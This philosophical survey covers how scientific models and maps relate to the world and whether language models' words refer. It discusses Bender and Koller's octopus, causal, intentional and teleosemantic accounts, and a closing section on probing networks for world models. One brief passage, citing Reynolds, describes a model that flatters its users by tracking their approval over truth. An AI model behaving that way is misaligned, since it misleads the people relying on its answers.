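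Van Fraassen answers with an example. Suppose he has drawn a graph to represent the growth of the deer population in Princeton, and a theory fits the graph. If someone asks whether the theory also fits the actual deer, he replies that for him these can't be separate questions. If he accepted the graph but doubted the fit with the deer, he would be saying that the population has grown in a certain way, but that for all he knows it hasn't. This resembles "It is so, but I do not believe that it is so", which could be true of somebody but nobody can sensibly assert. He calls the equivalence between fitting the graph and fitting the deer a pragmatic tautology. It holds only for the people whose graph it is, and it is not a law of logic.

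Gentile rejects this solution, and *On the Pragmatic Equivalence between Representing Data and Phenomena* (2022) argues that it depends on a false premise about what people commit themselves to when they represent something. The deer example does seem to leave something out, because a biologist may use a graph and still suspect that her volunteers missed some deer. She can send out more volunteers and draw it again. Someone who made up the figures and then came to believe them could also appeal to van Fraassen's tautology, so it can't explain why her graph deserves more trust.

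His own account of the double-slit experiment contains a better answer. The physicists chose how to divide the screen, what to count and how to smooth the curves, but they did not choose where the spots fell. If the spots had fallen differently, the experiment would not have refuted the mixture theory. So reality plays a role in science, even though physicists make the final comparison between sets of numbers.

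### Wallace's circle

In *Learning to Represent*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) accepts the circle but argues that it is harmless. An isomorphism, the strict form of structural correspondence, holds between mathematical structures. So if we say a model is isomorphic to a planet's motion, we can only mean it is isomorphic to some other representation of that motion. Many philosophers think a description in words can serve as that other representation and end the circle, but Wallace replies that words have the same problem.

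Someone in London who is asked what "London" refers to can wave her arms at her surroundings, but she might mean the South Bank or England. Otherwise she has to use more words, such as "the capital city of Britain". Statements of the kind Tarski used have the same problem. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true in German if and only if snow is white" is informative only to someone who already knows what the English word "snow" refers to.

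People learn languages anyway, and Wallace thinks they learn theories the same way. A physics student starts general relativity from theories she already knows. Her teachers introduce a geodesic, the path of a freely falling body, as a generalised straight line, and a planet's orbit as Newton's orbit plus a small correction. These comparisons are imperfect and break down where gravity is very strong. With practice she stops relying on them and comes to see Newton's theory as an approximation to Einstein's. By then she can't fully explain what she understands in simpler terms, just as fluent speakers can't fully explain the word "lachrymose". The dictionary defines it as "given to tears or weeping", but nobody would call a baby with colic lachrymose. Knowing the word means using it correctly, and Wallace says the same of knowing a theory.

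Other physicists can judge whether the student uses general relativity correctly. Wallace also gives a deeper answer, modelled on Davidson's interpreter of an unknown language. In his example, visiting aliens have a better theory of gravity, T. They work out that the student's theory has the mathematical structure X. They then choose the mapping ρ from X into T that makes the best sense of what she does, assuming that each feature of X represents whatever the corresponding feature of T represents. An interpreted theory is the pair (X, ρ). Since X and T are both mathematical structures, Reichenbach's puzzle about matching equations with a storm doesn't arise.

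If the student had to know T, the circle would be vicious. Wallace thinks this problem arises for the view that a model represents whatever a scientist intends it to represent. To form the intention, the scientist must already represent the system in some other way, which takes another intention, and so on without end. On Wallace's own account, the student only has to use X well.

He also denies that the chain of representations must begin with words. When his daughter was three and couldn't yet count to twenty, she understood that the bath water was hotter in some places than in others. He thinks she had grasped something mathematical, a quantity that varies continuously over a region, which logicians have trouble expressing in terms of objects and their properties.

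As a theory of reference, Wallace's account fails the regress test, as Davidson's does, because somebody would have to interpret the aliens' theory too. Wallace wouldn't be troubled by this, since he thinks we have access to the world only through some representation. The account does better on the question of knowledge, where it shows that models are no worse off than sentences. It also allows for a model to be wrong. Newton's theory can be used to describe any path a planet might take, but it also predicts a particular one. Astronomers could therefore use it to describe Mercury's orbit and discover that its prediction was slightly wrong.

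### When a prediction fails

Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory implies. Astronomers found this using measurements that depended on a great deal of theory, some of it Newton's, but that theory did not guarantee what they would find. So people can be surprised by what they measure, and can correct a model, without ever observing the world independently of all representation.

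But a surprise doesn't show which belief to correct. The Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) uses an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. You believe that A implies B, you observe A, and you don't observe B. You can give up the implication, decide that you were mistaken about A, or decide that B was there and you missed it. Logic rules out the combination but doesn't determine which part to reject. Quine (1969) made the same point about science in *Epistemology Naturalized*. He held that our beliefs are tested against experience together, so he concluded that a failed prediction shows only that something in a large block of theory is false.

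Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers found a planet straying from its predicted path and had to work out which of their assumptions was wrong. When the planet was Uranus, Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter closer to the sun explained Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found enough of it, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit without it. Astronomers could tell whether to correct the laws or their assumptions about what the solar system contained only by making further predictions and checking them.

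### Rivals that predict the same things

If two models agree about everything anyone could observe, further predictions can't help us choose between them. Some apparent examples are harmless. Physicists usually describe general relativity as a theory of curved spacetime, but they can also describe it as a theory of a field on flat spacetime. Wallace argues that these are two descriptions of one theory, because the mathematics is the same and physicists apply it to the world in the same way. They would become rivals only if the choice of words changed the models, for example if somebody insisted that spacetime must have the same overall shape as flat spacetime.

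Quine thought that there could be real alternatives even to our belief in tables. Stroud (1984), in *Naturalized Epistemology*, explains that Quine compared tables with molecules. A physicist believes in molecules because they simplify his account of what he can observe, although other theories could imply the same observations. Tables are related to the stimulation of our senses in the same way. Even all the stimulation that humans will ever have received would not rule out every other theory. We keep believing in tables because they give us the simplest and most manageable account.

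Simplicity is a good reason to use a theory, but it is less clear why the simpler of two theories should be more likely to be true. Quine answers that scientists rely on simplicity in every inquiry, whether they talk about it or not, so anyone who refuses to rely on it here would have to give up most of physics as well. He is right, but this shows that we can't manage without simplicity, not that it leads to the truth. Van Fraassen can avoid the question about molecules by believing only the part of a theory that concerns observable things, but he can't avoid it about tables, which are observable.

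Putnam discussed the most extreme rival in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In it, you have always been a brain in a vat of nutrients, and a computer sends your nerves the signals they would have received from a body in an ordinary world. The computer responds to what you try to do, so when you decide to raise your hand, you see it go up. All your predictions about your experience come out just as they do now. Stroud describes a similar case, in which a man has lived since birth in a locked room and knows only what appears on some television screens. From the screens alone, he could never know whether they show what is going on outside. He can compare one screen with another, as the traveller compared the map with the odometer, but he has no independent reason to think that either has anything to do with the world.

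Putnam argued that the thought "I am a brain in a vat" can't be true. A brain that has never had any contact with vats can't refer to them. Its word "vat" refers, at best, to a kind of image that the computer gives it, or to whatever in the computer produces the image. The brain is not inside anything of that kind, so its thought "I am a brain in a vat" is false. The thought is also false for people who are not in vats.

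Putnam's argument depends on a causal requirement for reference, which philosophers have had trouble stating precisely. Even if we accept the requirement, the argument helps less than it seems to. Someone whose brain was put in a vat last night learned the word "vat" from ordinary vats, so her thought that she is in one is true. A brain that has always been in a vat gains nothing from the argument either, because if the argument is right, the brain lacks even the words for what it doesn't know. Putnam's larger target was again the idea of a wholly independent world. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, quotes Putnam's proposal, from the book that contains the vat argument, that truth is "an idealization of rational acceptability". If so, a claim that ideal inquirers would have no reason to accept cannot be true, and we could not be in a perfectly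 undetectable vat. But this makes truth depend on what inquirers could find out, and many people would rather accept that we might be in such a vat.

One can also object that the vat story is needlessly complicated, since it requires both a computer and a full plan of the ordinary world for the computer to imitate. This objection is reasonable, but it again relies on simplicity.

### Using science to justify science

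The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* quotes Descartes's wish to "start again right from the foundations". Quine thought that this project had failed in two ways. He argued that nobody can prove scientific truths from observations, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed, and that nobody can translate statements about physical things into statements about experience. Carnap had tried to show how to do such a translation in 1928, but by 1936 he had settled for weaker links. Quine concluded that we should study how people actually build science out of their experience, instead of inventing ways they could have done it, so he wanted the study of knowledge to become part of psychology.

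The obvious objection is that using psychology to decide whether to trust science is circular, because psychology is itself a science. Quine replied that scruples against circularity "have little point" once we give up hope of deducing science from observation. If we only want to understand how science and observation are connected, we can use anything we know. He liked the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship while staying afloat in it.

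Stroud points out that the sceptic's problem reappears in Quine's work as the scientific discovery that we receive only a little information through our senses and go on to believe a great deal more. Quine treats this gap as something for scientists to explain. Stroud finds it hard to say whether Quine even tries to answer the older question of whether we know anything about the outside world.

*Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* reports that the main criticisms concern Quine's advice to settle for psychology, and mentions Jaegwon Kim's 1988 paper. Kim objected that a psychologist can tell us what causes people's beliefs, but not whether their evidence justifies them. In *Quine's naturalism*, Chen defends Quine against this charge and against the charges that his view is viciously circular and that he simply replaces traditional epistemology. Chen concludes that critics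 have largely misread him.

Whether it is viciously circular to check a method by using it depends partly on whether the check could have failed. If a fortune-teller consults her cards to find out whether the cards are reliable, we learn nothing from a yes. Scientific methods, by contrast, can reveal their own faults. Psychologists who relied on their eyes to run experiments have found that eyes mislead people in regular ways, for example by making one of two equal lines look longer, and they could find this because they could also use a ruler. This seems a good enough answer to the charge of vicious circularity, but it does not answer the brain-in-a-vat objection, because psychologists in a vat would discover the same illusions.

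### Do causes belong to the map?

These answers rely on causes, such as the road that turned the traveller's wheels. *No Causation without Reification*, a post discussed on LessWrong, argues that causation has never existed in the territory, meaning the world as opposed to our models of it. If you try to picture the world apart from any model, you will picture atoms or wave functions, and those are models too. The post accepts that some feature of the territory makes talk of causes useful, but says that people reify causation, or treat it as a thing, and then forget that they did so. The same goes for cups and everything else we name. The post argues that this mistake could be dangerous when an AI's safety depends on how it reasons about causes, because the AI might not divide up the world as its builders do.

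One commenter replied that this begs the question. If causes are not in the territory just because we can speak of them only by drawing a map, then apples and atoms are not there either, and we have learned nothing specific to causes. Another pointed out that "There is no causation in the territory" is a claim about the territory, so nobody can assert it if the territory is unknowable. The author answered that making any claim about the territory already puts you in the map. The claim is in the map, but what it describes need not be, just as a cup isn't made of the words that describe it.

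A commenter described a more moderate view, on which we choose how to divide up what is already in the territory. The traveller can choose whether to measure in miles or kilometres, but not what the odometer then shows. Her check requires only that some feature of the territory makes the reading depend on the distance, whether or not "cause" is the best word for it.

Yudkowsky takes a true belief to be one that corresponds to the world, but we can also use the comparison with maps just to explain why people act successfully. A traveller gets to town B because her map matches the roads, and it matches because surveyors measured them. We can call the map true, but the explanation doesn't need the word. The comparison objection does not arise for the traveller as we describe her, because we can look at both her map and the roads. But each of us is in her position with respect to our own beliefs,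 so this explanation is a small part of Quine's programme and is circular in the same way.

### Judging whole models

If we can test only large blocks of theory against observation, it may be a mistake to ask how likely each statement is to be true. Bayesians do this by giving every proposition a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and revising it with Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, argues that we should judge models instead, and that models can be more or less true.

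Ngo's example is the shape of the Earth. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from the centre. Together, these statements falsely imply that there are no mountains. Ngo would separate claims about the model from claims about how it relates to the world. The equal distances belong to the spherical model. How well that model fits the world is a separate matter: it is closer to the truth than a flat one, very good for astronomical calculations, and useless for deciding where to ski.

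He adds that Bayesians have little to say about where models come from. They measure evidence in bits, and each bit rules out half of the possibilities. This works well for guessing a stranger's name. But if a thousand doctoral students had each contributed one bit about how to unite quantum physics with general relativity, physicists could by now have picked the right theory from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. They haven't, because most of the work is constructing a candidate worth testing.

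Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to, but his definition failed for technical reasons. In machine learning, researchers measure a model's loss, which is roughly how badly it does on a set of test cases, but the result depends heavily on the cases they choose. For example, a model of the Earth as a sphere does well on questions about eclipses and badly on questions about ski slopes. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every computable model, so no one has to invent the models, but no real reasoner could carry it out.

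In the comments on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Wentworth agreed that people should think in terms of large models, but thought that degrees of truth were a step in the wrong direction. If someone tells you that a shop is 500 metres away and it is 520, the error is 20 metres, which is a distance and not an amount of falsehood. He also argued that Bayesians already judge propositions within models and compare models with one another. Treating error as a distance seems right for the shop and for the shape of the Earth, since a perfect sphere of the best size is nowhere wrong by more than about 20 km. But it leaves open which errors should count, a problem he had met himself when he asked what makes a street map accurate.

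Demski defended degrees of truth for a reason that applies to anyone who uses the same language to think and to describe how her beliefs fit the world. Such a language will contain sentences like "This sentence is false". If we call it true, it is false, and if we call it false, it is true. If truth instead comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and "X is false" has the value 1 − v when X has the value v, then the sentence needs a value with v = 1 − v, which is ½. This removes the contradiction, but to keep similar paradoxes out, the language can't contain a predicate that sharply separates complete truth from near-complete truth.

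The view that we know the world by having models that fit it survives the comparison objection and the loss-of-reality objection, because a model can fail a test that its holder did not rig. It also survives the charge of circularity, provided it isn't expected to persuade a sceptic who accepts no science at all. It does not prove that we are not brains in vats, but neither does any other theory on which our evidence comes through the senses. Its most serious unsolved problem is explaining what "fit" is. Nobody has found a general measure of how well a model fits the world, and the example of street maps suggests that fit depends on the user's purpose.

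## Do the words of language models refer?

A traveller can check her map against her odometer because the road turns her wheels. A language model trained only on text has no such instrument, and its only information about roads is what people have written about them. Theories of reference imply different answers about whether such a model's words refer, so it is a good case for comparing them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought that training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

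A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. It is trained mainly to predict the next word in a text. In an example from *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024), the model has to continue "the cat sat on the" with "mat". After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that control its calculations, to make the word that actually came next more likely. Developers then train the model on people's judgements of its answers to make it more helpful and accurate. Many current systems also look at images, search the web and run programs, but the argument about reference began with text.

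### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who message each other by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders.

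Their argument depends on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate. The octopus has received only form, so they conclude that neither it nor a model trained only on form can have learned meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the islander to notice the octopus eventually, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the islanders may never notice. This makes the story a better test, because whether the octopus would be caught is a different question from whether its messages mean anything.

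Even if Bender and Koller are right about what the octopus can learn, its words might still refer. Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms even though he never learned to tell an elm from a beech.

### Luke and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with a thought experiment in which ants wandering across the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

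Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short article that contained the same mistake. The only thing he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel, so his beliefs can't be what makes his word refer to Peano. What distinguishes him from the ants is that he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is Kripke's picture of names, and Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to a model that has trained on the same article:

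1. A word refers because of the history that connects a community's use of it with the thing, not because of what the speaker knows or has experienced.
2. The words in a model's training texts have such histories, even if the model has no way of finding them out.
3. So if the model belongs to the community whose words it learned, its words refer to what theirs do.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that a chatbot's ordinary-looking conversation is some reason to count it as a member of our speech community, but they don't claim to have shown that it is one. Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name to refer to the same thing as the person she learned it from. They suggest that a "lightweight" intention may be enough, like that of a child who uses names correctly but couldn't explain what reference is. They leave open whether models have even this kind of intention.

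Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with other people is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, which is good evidence that reference doesn't require sight or touch. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so nobody doubts that he has intentions, and the example doesn't help show whether a language model has them.

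According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can substitute for the intention, because developers build models to go on using words as their training texts do. The paper objects that training treats the texts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what the writers meant.

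The comparison is not quite fair. A count of "and" ignores nearly everything Kant wrote, whereas a model that didn't track what people write about Kant would be bad at predicting sentences about him. But a parrot's squawk also depends on what its owner says. Koch has to explain why continuing a pattern of use is enough for a model to refer but not for a parrot. Part of the answer could be that the model, unlike the parrot, uses the name in new sentences that fit what people say about its bearer.

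### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept that a speaker can refer to things she knows little about. They argue that the outputs are meaningless because an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, which language models lack.

To support the first premise, they describe a woman called Sita who sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that. Most people would still say Sita's statement was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had a better interpretation available. Other sentences leave more open. "Sita saw Maya from a distance.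 She was wearing her red glasses" doesn't settle who was wearing the glasses, or whose they were.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend this to all words. The same string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages. In Canadian English "boot" means footwear, but in British English it can also mean the luggage space of a car, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. She can do this without thinking about it, as long as she has separate concepts for, say, the animal and the sports equipment, and one of them leads her to say "bat".

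They give several reasons to think that models lack even these implicit intentions. Programs split text into tokens for efficiency, so a token need not be a unit of meaning. The string "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or a cricket bat. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. The same type of network can also learn from brain scans or protein data, and they see nothing in the network that would mark its vectors as standing for words.

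The claim about "bat" is the weakest of these. A model starts with one vector for the string but changes it to suit the surrounding words. Schüle's example is "play", which ends up with different representations in "the children play" and "theatrical play". If a state that occurs in sentences about caves leads the model to write "bat", the model looks rather like Sita, who has one concept and not the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that neither of the model's states is about animals or sports equipment. But that conclusion would need a theory of content, and they would have to show that the rival theories are wrong.

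They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and give the same answers as one trained on ours. Like Putnam's shuffle of "Ann", "Bob" and "Cat", this shows that nothing inside the model fixes what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that, because two identical models whose communities had different histories could refer to different things, as Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth do.

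People learn a lot from chatbots' answers, which is puzzling if the answers are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that we pretend a competent speaker wrote them. When we read a chatbot's statement that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we choose the interpretation most likely to teach us something. They call the result ersatz meaning, and compare it to the meaning we would read into the ants' trail. But the pretence works far better with chatbots than with ants, which must be because people who knew about bats wrote the training texts. A causal theorist will say that this connection to bats makes the chatbot's word "bat" refer.

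Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks the question is wrong because it assumes that words need something to connect them to the world. On this view, organisms are connected to the world, as a cat is when it tracks a mouse, and language only helps them coordinate. Cojocariu may be right to explain language by starting with organisms. But the word on the slip of paper marked HOT is about the weather even though the paper is not an organism, so we can still ask whether a chatbot's words refer.

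### The dominant source

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the requirement of intentions. In a 2021 book, they argued that theories of reference devised for human beings include features that matter only for humans, and that we should remove these before applying the theories to machines. On their view, a name labels a file of information, which for a machine is information it received in training. The name refers to the dominant causal source of that information. "Peano" refers to Peano because most of what the model absorbed under that name came ultimately from him, even if some of it is false. Gareth Evans explained "Madagascar" in much the same way.

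Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so the information a model has under that name may have no dominant source. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the name refers to him even when a chatbot is telling a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score. A model that represents names differently in different contexts could keep separate files for different famous Muhammads. But the bank customer may not appear in the training texts, so a principle about training can't make the name refer to him. Cappelen and Dever would have to extend their principle to information that arrives during a conversation. The philosopher Jessica Pepp similarly suggests that a chatbot comes into contact with things through what its users tell it about them.

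Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that having a cause is not enough to make something a representation, since everything has causes. The determinacy test is still a problem, because what a model absorbed about Peano came both from him and from the historians who wrote about him. "Dominant" therefore has to be defined to exclude the historians.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Teleosemantics adds a condition that most effects don't meet, which is that something selected them for carrying information. Coelho Mollo and Millière, summarising the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* that they published in 2026, argue that a model's internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

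1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

They think models trained on text meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. We depend on similar chains when we learn about quarks or ancient cities from books.

Training is less obviously a form of selection. In natural selection, animals with useful traits leave more offspring, whereas training adjusts the parameters of a single model. But Papineau counts learning as selection, and training resembles learning closely enough that we have little reason to exclude it.

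Training compares a language model's predictions with text, not with the things the text describes. Suppose a model considers only three ways to continue "Paris is the capital of", and gives "France" a score of 2 and "Texas" and "fashion" a score of 0 each. It converts each score z into a probability by dividing eᶻ by the sum of eᶻ for all three words. "France" gets e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79, and the others get about 0.11 each. If the next word in the text is "France", training raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.11. If the text mistakenly said "Texas", the same rule would raise the score for "Texas" instead.

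In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2026) examines an algorithm that produces embeddings, vectors that represent words. He argues that embeddings have content, but that this content concerns the contexts in which words appear. In Millikan's terms, they are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. If he is right, the vector for "cat" is about the contexts in which people write "cat", not about cats.

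Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that word prediction alone gives only limited support for reference to the world. They think such reference is most plausible in formal domains. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces because this helps it predict the next move.

They rely mainly on the later training. When developers reward factually accurate answers, success depends on the facts, so the states that survive do so because they carry information about the world. But the frog problem arises here too, because people can reward only the answers they believe to be accurate. A state that tracks the truth would have earned the same rewards as one that tracks what the raters think is true, except where the raters were mistaken.

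*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a model that flatters its users. Such a model may be tracking their approval very accurately, but approval is the wrong thing to track if we want the truth. Automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, avoid this problem to the extent that the checks are good.

Schüle thinks that the later training mostly controls what a model says and leaves its grasp of word meanings much as it was. If that is right and reference depends on this training, two models could have nearly the same command of the word "Paris" although only one of them refers to the city. This is also odd, but a teleosemanticist can accept it, as Millikan accepted that an exact double of a human being would have no beliefs. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) looks for an account of what models represent that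 doesn't rely on their histories.

A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary asked how a language model differs from a simple automatic controller, since people shape both and judge whether they succeed. A teleosemanticist can answer that both have functions, and that it doesn't matter that people did the selecting, because those people's thoughts got their content from natural selection and learning. On this view, the regress of explaining one thing's content by another's ends outside the machine.

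Because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference makes error possible. If "Paris" in a chatbot's answer refers to Paris, then "Paris is in Germany" is false, not just an unusual string of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states might divide up the world quite differently from human concepts, in which case the states could have content that none of our words expresses.

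### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject an assumption behind the octopus thought experiment, that meaning depends on reference. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, which is how it relates to a person's other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice or a prime number, but people who have these concepts know how they relate to other concepts. A model can learn such relations from text. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so we can't tell just from the fact that it was trained to predict words.

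The view is most convincing for words like "and". It holds that anyone who will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer both A and B from "A and B", means *and* by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic gate follows the same pattern without meaning anything. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false, and they deny that a model's outputs are statements.

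Piantadosi and Hill could answer that a model's "and" connects thousands of sentences with roles of their own, while the gate has only two inputs and one output. This difference is real but doesn't help explain reference, because a whole network of roles can fit more than one set of things, as in Putnam's shuffle. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a chatbot's words could have much of the meaning that ours have, but their roles alone would not make "cat" refer to cats.

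### Borrowed reference

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses an example to show that names can refer without anyone having the bearer in mind. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message addressed to "SAMUEL" about buying a car. Nobody at the bank was thinking of either man, but the name refers to the one who gave it on the form that led to the message. The standing intentions of programmers, bank staff and customers are enough for the name to refer.

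On this account, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth, although it has no intentions. ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false in a similar way, because its designers built it to give true answers. An exact duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident would not state truths, because nobody would have designed it to, and it would not have been trained on anything people wrote.

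But the bank's computer has a record that one customer created, and the chatbot has no such record for Peano. A general intention that the chatbot's answers be true doesn't determine which man a sentence about "Peano" must be true of. Presumably the training texts determine that. If so, the account depends on the same connection as Koch's. On both accounts, the meaning comes from what people wrote.

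The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies mean what the originals meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copy has a meaning only because the copying preserves what the original meant, and they think that a model responds to statistical patterns in its training texts, not to what the texts mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model, unlike a photocopier, mostly writes new sentences. But a new sentence such as "Hot now, but take an umbrella" means something the first time anyone writes it, because its words already have meanings. So a model would need to inherit the meanings of words and the rules for combining them.

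If a chatbot's words do refer in this borrowed way, they refer as much as the words in a book do, but language models would not show how reference starts.

### Profiles instead of verdicts

Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that reference is not a single link between a word and a thing. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge whether someone is talking about Paris by what she can do with the word, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting correction, putting the same point differently and drawing the right conclusions. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People acquire theirs partly by seeing and remembering things. Language models can acquire only a derivative version, from the traces that people's dealings with Paris leave in their writing. Training turns those traces into numerical relations, and sentences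 about capital cities and about the Louvre then call up different parts of the profile.

This is a good description of what it takes to use a name well but a weaker account of reference, since Luke refers to Peano even though his profile for "Peano" is nearly empty. A chatbot could have a far richer profile than Luke's, and we would still have to ask what connects it to Peano himself.

Reynolds keeps the two questions apart. Grant that a system's words refer, and ask whether it could find and correct a new mistake about the things they refer to. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a laboratory with a calibrated instrument, or from a text-only model because such figures are common in that sort of report. The sentence is true in the same circumstances either way, but only the laboratory has a way of noticing if it is wrong. Reynolds lists five requirements for being able to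 correct mistakes, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Changes in the thing itself must reach the system.
2. The system must be able to detect that something doesn't match.
3. The check must not simply repeat the original error.
4. The mismatch must be specific enough to show what needs correcting.
5. The system must be able to make the correction in time.

If a monitor correctly warns that a thermometer has drifted but everyone ignores the warning, the arrangement meets every requirement except the last. The octopus and Izzy do badly on the first requirement. Reynolds notes that information missing from the messages can't correct what is in them, so neither can correct a mistake that nobody mentions. People still give opposite verdicts on whether their words refer.

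Reynolds's scheme predicts that searching medical guidelines will improve a chatbot's answers to questions the guidelines cover, but not to questions about a patient's condition today, which need a measurement. Reynolds would count equal improvement on both as evidence against the scheme. So far Reynolds has only proposed such tests and tried the analysis on simulated data, which can't show how real systems behave.

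### Do language models vindicate Saussure?

The LessWrong complaint was that computers explain meaning and semiotics doesn't. Leif Weatherby argues, on the contrary, that language models bear out Saussure, one of the founders of semiotics. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a "deep connection" between how models learn word vectors and an idea from structural linguistics. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. Models apply this idea by giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

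Saussure's example of "sheep" and "mutton" shows how this could work. English texts use "sheep" near words like "flock" and "graze", and "mutton" near words like "roast". Saussure had to mention the meat to explain how the two words differ in value, but a model with enough text can learn the difference without ever encountering an animal or a meal.

This is strong support for the claim that much of meaning shows up in the relations among words, but it doesn't show that those relations would exist without the things the words refer to. As Rhee says of Paris and the Louvre, the words occur together because of how people have visited, mapped and argued about the city. Similarly, "mutton" occurs near "roast" because people roast mutton. A model can learn this pattern without any contact with mutton, but people could not have produced it without that contact.

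Saussure's theory of the sign leaves out the things that words refer to, so even a language model that fitted the theory perfectly would not settle whether its words refer.

| Theory | Do the model's words refer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning links form to something outside language (Bender and Koller) | No | Text supplies only form |
| Meaning needs the producer's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No | Models have no intentions that could select one meaning |
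| Reference passes from speaker to speaker (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes, if the model belongs to the community | The words it learned already had histories |
| A name refers to the main source of the information under it (Cappelen and Dever) | Yes, where one source dominates | Only the causes of the information matter |
| A state refers to what training selected it to track (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Yes, for some models | Rewards for accuracy depend on the world |
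| The same theory, applied to word embeddings (Mallory) | Not to things in the world | Embeddings are about the contexts of words |
| Meaning is conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | They can have meaning without it | Relations among concepts can come from text |
| Reference comes from designers' intentions (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*) | Yes, derivatively | People built the model to give true answers |
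| Signs get their value from other signs (Saussure) | No verdict | The thing is not part of the sign |

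## Do trained networks contain models of the world?

Several of these answers depend on what happens inside a network. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires an internal state that carries information about a thing and that training kept because it does so, while Piantadosi and Hill's requires internal states that relate to one another as concepts do. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such states in networks trained only to predict what comes next. They often describe their goal as finding a world model, meaning a model of whatever produced the training data, in the sense that a street map is a model of a city.

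### Reading a network and editing it

As a network processes a sentence or a list of moves, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a formula that estimates some fact from those numbers. To look for a map inside a language model, for instance, researchers record its activations for thousands of place names, fit a formula that turns them into latitudes and longitudes, and test it on names they left out of the fitting. They usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the formula accounts for. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

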